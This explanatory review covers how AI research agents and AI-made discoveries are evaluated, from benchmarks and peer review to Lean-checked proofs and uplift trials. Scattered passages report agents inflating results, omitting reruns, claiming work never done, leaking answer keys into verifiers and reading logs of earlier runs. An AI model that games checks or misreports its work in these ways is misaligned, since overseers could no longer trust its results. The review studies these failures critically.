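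InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations are prone to different errors. InnovationEval would give full credit to an agent that matched SDPO in a completely different way, whereas a grader with a favourite approach might not. But its score depends on a single paper. SDPO might be unusually hard or easy to match, and a share of 15% on this task doesn't mean that agents can do 15% of AI research. The graders of the shadow evaluations could recognise an interesting side result, such as the finding about style and misalignment, which would have earned nothing in InnovationEval.

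Neither experiment included people working under the same conditions as the agents. Owen and Bye chose a paper that reported a success, but many projects by human researchers fail and never produce a paper. A capable team with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO, and a researcher with six days might not have impressed Africa or Nguyen. The experiments show that these agents didn't match good finished research, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher on an ordinary project.

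The two studies differ most in how honestly their agents reported results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Owen and Bye found inflated results from both of their agents. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding in the TabPFN project, but left its reruns out of its InnovationEval report. One possible reason is that InnovationEval had a score that agents could raise through reruns, while a paper has no such score and can be completed even if it honestly reports a failure.

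However, agents can misreport their work even when there is no score. For the 135 papers that Welleck describes, scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, along with the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Of those papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

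## Choosing questions and judging results without an automatic score

Deciding whether a paper's question was worth studying is much harder than catching an invented number, which a careful reader can do by comparing the paper with the records of its experiments. It takes research judgment, the ability to choose worthwhile questions, tell strong evidence from weak and know when to change course. No program returns the right answer for these decisions, so research judgment is hard to train and test.

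Scientists often learn late whether a question was worth pursuing. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that others in his field were hostile to the finding for several years, and that he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. An agent in Karpathy's *autoresearch* loop learns within about five minutes whether its last change helped. A scientist who spends two years on each question gets such feedback about 20 times in a 40-year career, and never learns what the questions they didn't pursue would have led to.

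Slow feedback also makes models harder to train. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America points out that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers could instead reward a model when experts like its proposals, but experts disagree, and a favourable opinion is only a forecast of how the research will turn out.

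### Better study designs, weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether models can choose good questions in political science. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, with summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.

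Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates in American politics. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4 won only 9% of the comparisons on design. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model beat Snyder's papers on design. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates people who are otherwise alike. For example, to find out whether holding office helps a politician win the next election, a researcher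 can compare candidates who barely won with those who barely lost.

The comparison favours the models in two ways. Snyder had to design his studies around records that exist, while a model's proposal can rely on records nobody kept. Many of his papers are also decades old, so the models could use methods social scientists have developed since. Beating those papers is good evidence that the models know modern study design, but weaker evidence that they could carry out a better study than Snyder would today.

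Most models still lost on the value of their questions. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in a field like theirs. They suggest that people may value a question partly because another person asked it. The comparison was blind, so this could hardly explain the models' losses unless the graders could recognise the models' style.

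If the verdicts on questions had been pure noise, the models would have won about half the time. But graders can share a weak preference even when their individual verdicts hardly agree. Suppose each grader independently picks the better question 60% of the time. Two graders will then agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Over 200 comparisons, a 60% preference would still stand out from chance. A majority vote on a single pair of questions, however, would need about 65 such graders to be right 95% of the time. Graders like these could show that models ask worse questions on average, but a few of them would be of little use to a scientist choosing a project.

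Hall and Myers also cite a rival claim from October 2026. The organisation P-Zero charted what it calls AI's "experimental research taste" and concluded that this taste had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert baseline. The chart covers AI research, which Hall and Myers describe as a much cleaner field than political science.

The two results may not conflict. Someone with good experimental taste might be skilled at choosing the next experiment once a project's aim is settled. An evaluator can score that skill by running the candidate experiments and seeing which help. SnyderBench also tests the choice of aim, and has no such check. A claim to outperform experts also depends on who the experts were and how much time they had. A doubled score on a new scale needn't mean that the choices are twice as valuable.

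### METR's tests of judgment

For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, METR tested models' judgment by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, which is work its own staff do. METR researchers scored the designs, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

If the staff find no useful designs, the strength of that evidence depends on how many they read. Finding none in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four, while finding none in 100 would limit the rate to about 3%. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many human proposals the same staff would find useful, since most ideas for evaluations probably fail.

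Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR places newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar." Apparently a design can clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Using human ratings as the standard limits what such tests can measure, because a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

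METR also distinguishes between verifiable and open-ended work in its assessments of individual Claude models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

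Later assessments have included more tests of judgment, but their firmest conclusions are still about verifiable work. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included exercises in conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. But its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. When METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it relied mainly on a low-budget NanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. A speedrun can support that conclusion, but it can't show whether the model would choose a sensible measure of success when nobody supplies one, which Mythos 5 failed to do.

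Anthropic found similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.2 when it tested whether the model could help people create biological threats. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's report on the test. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. But no submission had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model helped a great deal with reading and computation, but the teams still needed someone who could tell which of its suggestions mattered.

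### What one accepted paper proves

Scientists usually rely on peer review when there is no automatic score. In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used it to test its system The AI Scientist. The company's staff picked three of the system's papers from a larger batch and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers accepted one of the three, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

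Workshops are less selective than the conferences that host them, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. A system whose papers each had a 30% chance would have at least one accepted 66% of the time. The weaker system would also be more than twice as likely to have exactly one of three accepted, at 44% compared with 19%. Sakana showed that an AI system could write a paper that passes review, but not that its papers were as good as the average submission. The company judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

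Reviewers also often disagree with one another. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. This randomness favours anyone who can submit many papers, because each submission is another chance of acceptance. Best-of-k results make an unreliable agent look better than it is for the same reason.

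### Reviewers that run the code

Human reviewers would struggle to keep up with systems that write papers this cheaply, which makes AI reviewers attractive. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a large trial in which AI agents reviewed one another's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, led the trial. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

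The agents developed some good scientific habits. Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected one of their own claims. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and negative results attracted as many citations as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested.

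One laboratory also founded a journal, whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If a journal received equal numbers of broken and corrected drafts, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was broken only from 50% to 52%. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

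Reviewers that examined the code did much better. During a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. A hundred seconds after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

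A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts that ran on the original data. The results overturned the study's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Such scripts turn a matter of opinion into a verifiable task, but only for criticisms that a computation can settle, which excludes the complaint that a result doesn't matter.

The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting that an experiment had found no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

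### Few new ideas

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Matching claims to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
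| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

These ratings deserve little weight. The Gemini judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same project failed a simple check using scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Ratings of papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from those of the human papers.

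A second comparison found a larger gap in originality. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on this subject with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, measure or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Improvements over the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. The agents mostly did no more than diagnose problems in test settings they had built themselves.

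This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human papers had been through a selection process that rewards novelty and the agent studies had not. Suppose only half of all human manuscripts introduce something new, and conferences accept 36% of those but 4% of the rest. Then 90% of the accepted papers would introduce something new, as in the real sample. The fair comparison would then be between 50% of human manuscripts and 20% of agent studies. The agents would still be well behind, but by less than the published figures suggest.

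Adding more agents didn't solve the problem. Maier reports that citation chains between the agents' studies were no deeper than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

### Whether current systems are built for discovery

Bisht and colleagues argue that such failures follow from how developers build these systems. They confine the argument to natural science and accept that agents can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker responds within seconds. In their view, larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough to produce an autonomous AI scientist, though they don't claim that one is impossible. They give four reasons: how projects are chosen, what the training data leave out, how post-training narrows a model's ideas, and what benchmarks measure.

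In discussing how projects are chosen, Bisht and colleagues cite the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and dismissing the rest as unimportant. In the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in a lithium battery, for example, an AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, but somebody has to decide whether conductivity is the most pressing problem, or whether stability or ease of manufacture matters more. As evidence, the paper cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. The analysis found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

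That analysis is about people who use AI tools, so it can't show how an agent would choose questions. The narrowing was also modest, at less than 5%. The evidence from SnyderBench is more direct, but it comes from a field where experts barely agree on what a good question is.

The argument about missing data is stronger. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, along with practical knowledge that experienced researchers rarely write down, such as which published recipes don't work as described. A model trained on those papers gets little practice at recognising when to abandon an idea. But Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new compounds. So researchers can collect the missing knowledge and train models on it. This should be easier in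 machine learning than in chemistry because the experiments run on computers and failed runs leave logs, and an AI company may have years of them.

Much post-training rewards answers that human raters prefer, which may push models towards familiar ideas. To test whether models produce a narrow range of ideas, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers on materials and biology and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. They also estimated the effective number of distinct ideas, which would be 1 for ten identical hypotheses and 10 for ten completely different ones. Asking one model ten times gave 2.9, and asking ten models once each gave only 3.6.

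A laboratory that consults several models therefore gets less variety than it might expect. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, and Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with their explanation. Testing it would require comparing models before and after preference training. Scientists who read the same paper might also propose similar next steps, so the models' scores need to be compared with scores for human scientists. A partial remedy is to give each agent a different area to explore, which kept the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study from all settling on the same few approaches.

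Critics object that most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, while real investigations take many steps and change direction. This criticism fits older tests better than ASI-Bench or the shadow evaluations. It also gives a reason to doubt high scores, but doesn't show that a system can't carry out such investigations. Naam argues that evaluators prefer tasks a machine can mark, so benchmarks overrepresent tidy ones.

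The most troubling evidence that Bisht and colleagues cite comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who studied how agents reason in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and changed their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26%. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds won't fix the problem. But given the same figures, better models might fix it, which supports the opposing view.

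### Could training supply the missing judgment?

Bisht and colleagues reply that models can't learn from more published successes what they would learn from failed experiments, and that a larger model trained towards the same consensus will repeat it more fluently. This is a reasonable objection to scale alone, but it doesn't rule out different training. Bisht and colleagues themselves propose training models on public reviews of papers and research proposals, on a register of AI-generated hypotheses that includes the failures, and on simulators that check predictions about the physical world.

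Rewarding a model for satisfying reviewers could teach it to leave out limitations. The text-only referees in the agents' journal objected to corrected drafts because the authors had admitted a limitation. Simulators don't penalize such admissions, but a model can exploit their errors just as agents exploit flaws in a scorer, and a simulator can't determine which problem is worth solving.

Recent progress gives some support to the view that the limits will fall. Within about a year, models' study designs went from losing to Snyder's to beating them, and models went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to borderline above it. Study design may have improved faster than question choice because designs are easier to criticise than questions. A reader can look for another explanation that a design fails to exclude, but has no comparable method for checking whether a question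 matters.

AI research could also speed up while this problem remains unsolved. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic still had human researchers to choose the questions.

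A direct test of how well agents choose questions would have agents and scientists each pick a set, give both sets the same staff and computing budget, and compare the results. For questions that take years to pay off, the models being tested would be obsolete before anyone knew the results.

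## Discoveries on problems whose answers can be checked

Mathematicians settled long ago that the famous open problems in their field are worth solving, so nobody has to wait years to find out. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. For 80 years mathematicians failed to prove or disprove the answer he conjectured. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this took only a straightforward query to a chatbot. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

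Such a result is hard to dismiss as tuning. Mathematicians call a person's proof of a famous conjecture a discovery even if somebody else posed the problem a century earlier, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a stricter rule. By October there were hundreds of examples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

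### Two proofs and a broken signature scheme

One of the largest results is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus. When many small ripples reach the same spot together, they can make a tall peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing is always brief, so that waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, recounts that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The key to the proof is a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed.

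Local smoothing would imply other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture. A shape that contains a needle pointing in every direction can have zero volume if the needles overlap enough. The Kakeya conjecture limits this overlap by requiring the shape to have the same dimension, a finer measure of size, as the space around it. It is connected to waves because mathematicians can break a wave into narrow beams, and places where many beams cross resemble places where many needles overlap. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

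Google DeepMind's December result is about factorisation. Every whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. In a system that includes √−5, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians measure this failure with the class group. If the class group has only one element, factorisation is unique.

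DeepMind's theorem concerns the elements of this group that give 1 when raised to the fifth power. The number of these elements is always a power of five, such as 1, 5 or 25. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that this number averages exactly 2 across the number systems formed with the square root of a negative number. If it were never more than 5, an average of 2 would mean that a quarter of the systems had five such elements and the rest had one.

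新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971 but could not show that the average for fifth powers had any limit. The best earlier bound, from 2000, let the average grow roughly as X^(1/4), where X measures the size of the systems considered, so it allowed an average of around 1,000 when X is a trillion. DeepMind's agents proved in 191 pages that the average is 2.

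The cryptographic case had more immediate consequences. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and every extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

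| | Local smoothing | Cohen–Lenstra | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Sogge, in 1991 | Cohen and Lenstra, in 1984 | HAWK's designers, by entering it for a standard that experts would try to break |
| Who guided the work | Nobody outside OpenAI until the proof was complete | Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind | One researcher |
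| What checked the answer | Lean, a proof checker | Lean | The designers accepted the attack and withdrew HAWK |
| Who judged its importance | Specialists who had tied it to other central conjectures | Number theorists, over four decades | Cryptographers choosing a new standard |

Guidance seems the easiest of these human contributions to remove. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that Cogentic, one of the two agent systems behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof, had written six papers in November from problem statements alone, with no mathematician taking part. One proves a faster guaranteed running time for factoring large numbers, the first improvement of its kind since 1992. But the constant in its running-time formula is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the method people use in practice, so it won't speed up any real computation. A reader needs to know the field to see why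 the result is still interesting.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first states the claim precisely: if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k, which is m + n, and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) by citing a rule of arithmetic already in Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the assumptions, the rules of logic or an earlier theorem, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It checks a proof of local smoothing in the same way, but with far more steps.

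Lean also accepts user-declared axioms without proof, so a dishonest or careless author could declare the hard part of a theorem to be an axiom. According to 新智元, DeepMind's proofs add no axioms of their own. Anyone with the code can repeat the check. OpenAI published its code along with the local smoothing proof, but DeepMind's release was still to come, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

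A Lean certificate is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. A useless change to a training script can score well by luck, but unless Lean's kernel has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof, however many an agent submits. A training change that works on small models can also fail on larger ones, while a theorem proved for every dimension holds however large the dimension is.

However, Lean only checks the statement it is given. Suppose somebody translates a conjecture into Lean and accidentally assumes that a certain number is both even and odd. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the conjecture. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is fairly easy for a short, famous conjecture but a lot of work for hundreds of obscure ones. Of OpenAI's 372 October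 results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Lean also doesn't test whether a theorem is important or trivial. It certifies a correct proof that 7,391 + 2,608 = 9,999 just as it certifies a correct proof of local smoothing.

A certificate also does not mean that anyone understands why a theorem holds. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes his reaction when OpenAI solved a problem he had left open in 2016. He presumes that the proof is correct, since it supposedly has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. The proof continues from where his own paper stopped, using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. He found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning interesting but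 opaque.

### The dispute over posed problems

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists issued the Declaration on Math and AI. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by Tao (2026), one of the signatories, gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that in the past, people could rarely solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a good sign that someone had found some. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching those ideas. If companies use the same problems as a benchmark and solve them in quick succession, solutions may accumulate without this work.

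The medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier research. Credit was already in dispute over OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning that he and a colleague were working on a related one with a particular method. OpenAI denies this. Such disputes also matter for judging autonomy, because an outsider can't easily tell how much a model's result depended on people who had already found a promising approach.

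Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while for others the reverse is true, and he thinks it is good that the field has both. He does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him when he met the subject later. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models but has never paid him.

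In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends AI mathematics more directly. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds it odd to blame machines for producing results in bulk when universities have rewarded people for doing so for decades.

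Much of this argument is about what is good for mathematics, not whether the agents made autonomous discoveries. Their theorems are new and correct, and specialists have long thought such results worth having, so it is reasonable to call them discoveries. The discoveries weren't fully autonomous, because people supplied the questions. That contribution is larger than it may seem, since a conjecture becomes famous after many people have tried the questions around it and found that this one matters.

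The best argument against a sharp distinction between bounded tasks and scientific discovery is that producing a long proof takes some research judgment. A 191-page proof contains many intermediate claims that nobody posed in advance, and the agents had to decide which ones to pursue and which to drop. But they had a fixed goal, since an intermediate claim was useful if it helped to prove the final theorem. A scientist who starts from a puzzling observation often has no comparable goal.

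*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems trained to earn rewards can go beyond human knowledge. One of their examples is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which broke the game's conventions and helped AlphaGo win. They think the same kind of learning can speed up science if it has well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgment. In mathematics, people usually provide the objectives, and the proof checker Lean does much of the verification.

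### EurekaBench

Understanding is harder to test than correctness. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to test it outside mathematics, and cite the declaration as part of their motivation. They worked with scientists to choose 26 partly solved problems in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, chemistry and computer science. Each problem starts with a puzzling observation. In one, two models of turbulence in a planned fusion reactor agree on how well the reactor holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power it will produce. The agent has four hours, one H100 chip and a simulator for running experiments. It must submit an explanation of the mechanism behind the observation, a program that makes predictions from that mechanism, and a log of its experiments.

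The benchmark has three kinds of test. The first checks whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field. The second measures how well the program predicts data the agent hasn't seen. For the third, the scientists wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about insights that a perfect mechanism would support, such as why Antarctic ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched. Two AI judges decide whether each insight follows from the agent's mechanism, and they may run further experiments. The combined score is the share of all prediction and insight points that the agent earns, but it falls to zero on any problem where the mechanism violates a basic assumption.

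| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insights (%) | Problems with a violated assumption | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 | 19.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 | 12.9 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 | 63.7 |

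The best agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms but supported far fewer insights. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same predictive accuracy, yet their insight scores differed by 13 points, so good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched a target, then presented the result as a mechanism. In the fusion task, Fable 5.1 identified a possible simulation artefact but never ran the experiment that would have shown whether the effect was real.

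The comparison favors the human scientists. Their scores come from published research, which probably took far longer than four hours, and many of the questions come from that same research. An agent that found a different but equally interesting insight would get no credit for it. But the AI judges also did some of the agents' reasoning. When Geng and colleagues took away the judges' simulator, Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Expert reviewers also thought some of the judges' verdicts were too lenient. A fusion scientist rated Fable 5.1's submission above the others they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

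Geng and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems. The points it earned for insight raised its combined score by a further 32.5 percentage points on one problem and 15.8 on the other. Telling it only that a good mechanism should open up new research added 10.0 and 7.9. Although two problems are a small sample, the results suggest that the agent could have found many of the missing insights if it had known what to look for, but scientists facing a new phenomenon have no such list of questions.

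### When nature is the check

No program can certify a law of nature the way Lean certifies a theorem. If a prediction succeeds in 20 experiments out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. A failed prediction is ambiguous too, because the hypothesis may be wrong, the sample contaminated or the instrument badly calibrated. Each further test also takes time and material.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes trials of one part of this work. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, built an AI scientist called Albert and tested it in five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world followed about five invented rules unlike those on Earth, so memorized answers wouldn't work. Within Albert, separate agents proposed hypotheses, chose which to test and ran experiments with three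 to six simulated instruments. They repeated this for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Scores had risen a great deal over the previous six months, and both models are now several versions old. The trials are good evidence that models can plan their own experiments and use them to discover rules they have never seen.

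ARIA's scoring was lenient, however. It counted the best of three runs in each world and deducted nothing for wrong rules. An agent that proposed ten rules, five of them correct, would score as well as one that proposed only the correct five. A laboratory using the first agent would still have to work out which five were correct. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another.

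In a second set of trials, Albert had to combine 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and every experiment lowered its score. ARIA ran each version 50 times and found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting Albert write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs. Programs sometimes helped, but at other times the agent got stuck debugging for long stretches.

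Even these experiments used up only points, and the simulated instruments always worked. ARIA acknowledges that it tested scientific search under controlled rules, not discovery in a real laboratory. There, an agent that got an unexpected reading would also have to work out whether it had found a new law or a faulty sensor, which might take another week and a fresh sample.

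## Measuring how much AI helps a researcher on a fixed task

An AI model can help a scientist even if it can't choose a good question or tell whether an unexpected result comes from a new law or a faulty sensor. The scientist can make those decisions and leave some of the coding, reading or calculation to the model. Uplift is the improvement that access to an AI system causes in a person's speed or results, relative to a stated comparison. A figure for uplift is hard to interpret without that comparison, which might be the same work done without AI or with an older model.

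Uplift is hard to measure in everyday work because people with AI don't do quite the same work as people without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers with AI may write longer code that does nothing extra, or split one change into several small ones. This increases the number of lines or changes without making anyone more productive.

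A bounded task removes this problem because everyone has the same goal, starting point, time and scorer. If researchers are randomly assigned which AI they use, a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Fixing the question makes the task a poor test of autonomous discovery, but it helps here because researchers who chose different questions would be hard to compare. The result covers only the steps in the task, however, so it can't show whether AI helps a researcher pick a better project.

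### METR's pilot

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR published the results of the fine-tuning pilot on 30 November 2026. They randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. METR calls an attempt by a person working with AI a hybrid run.

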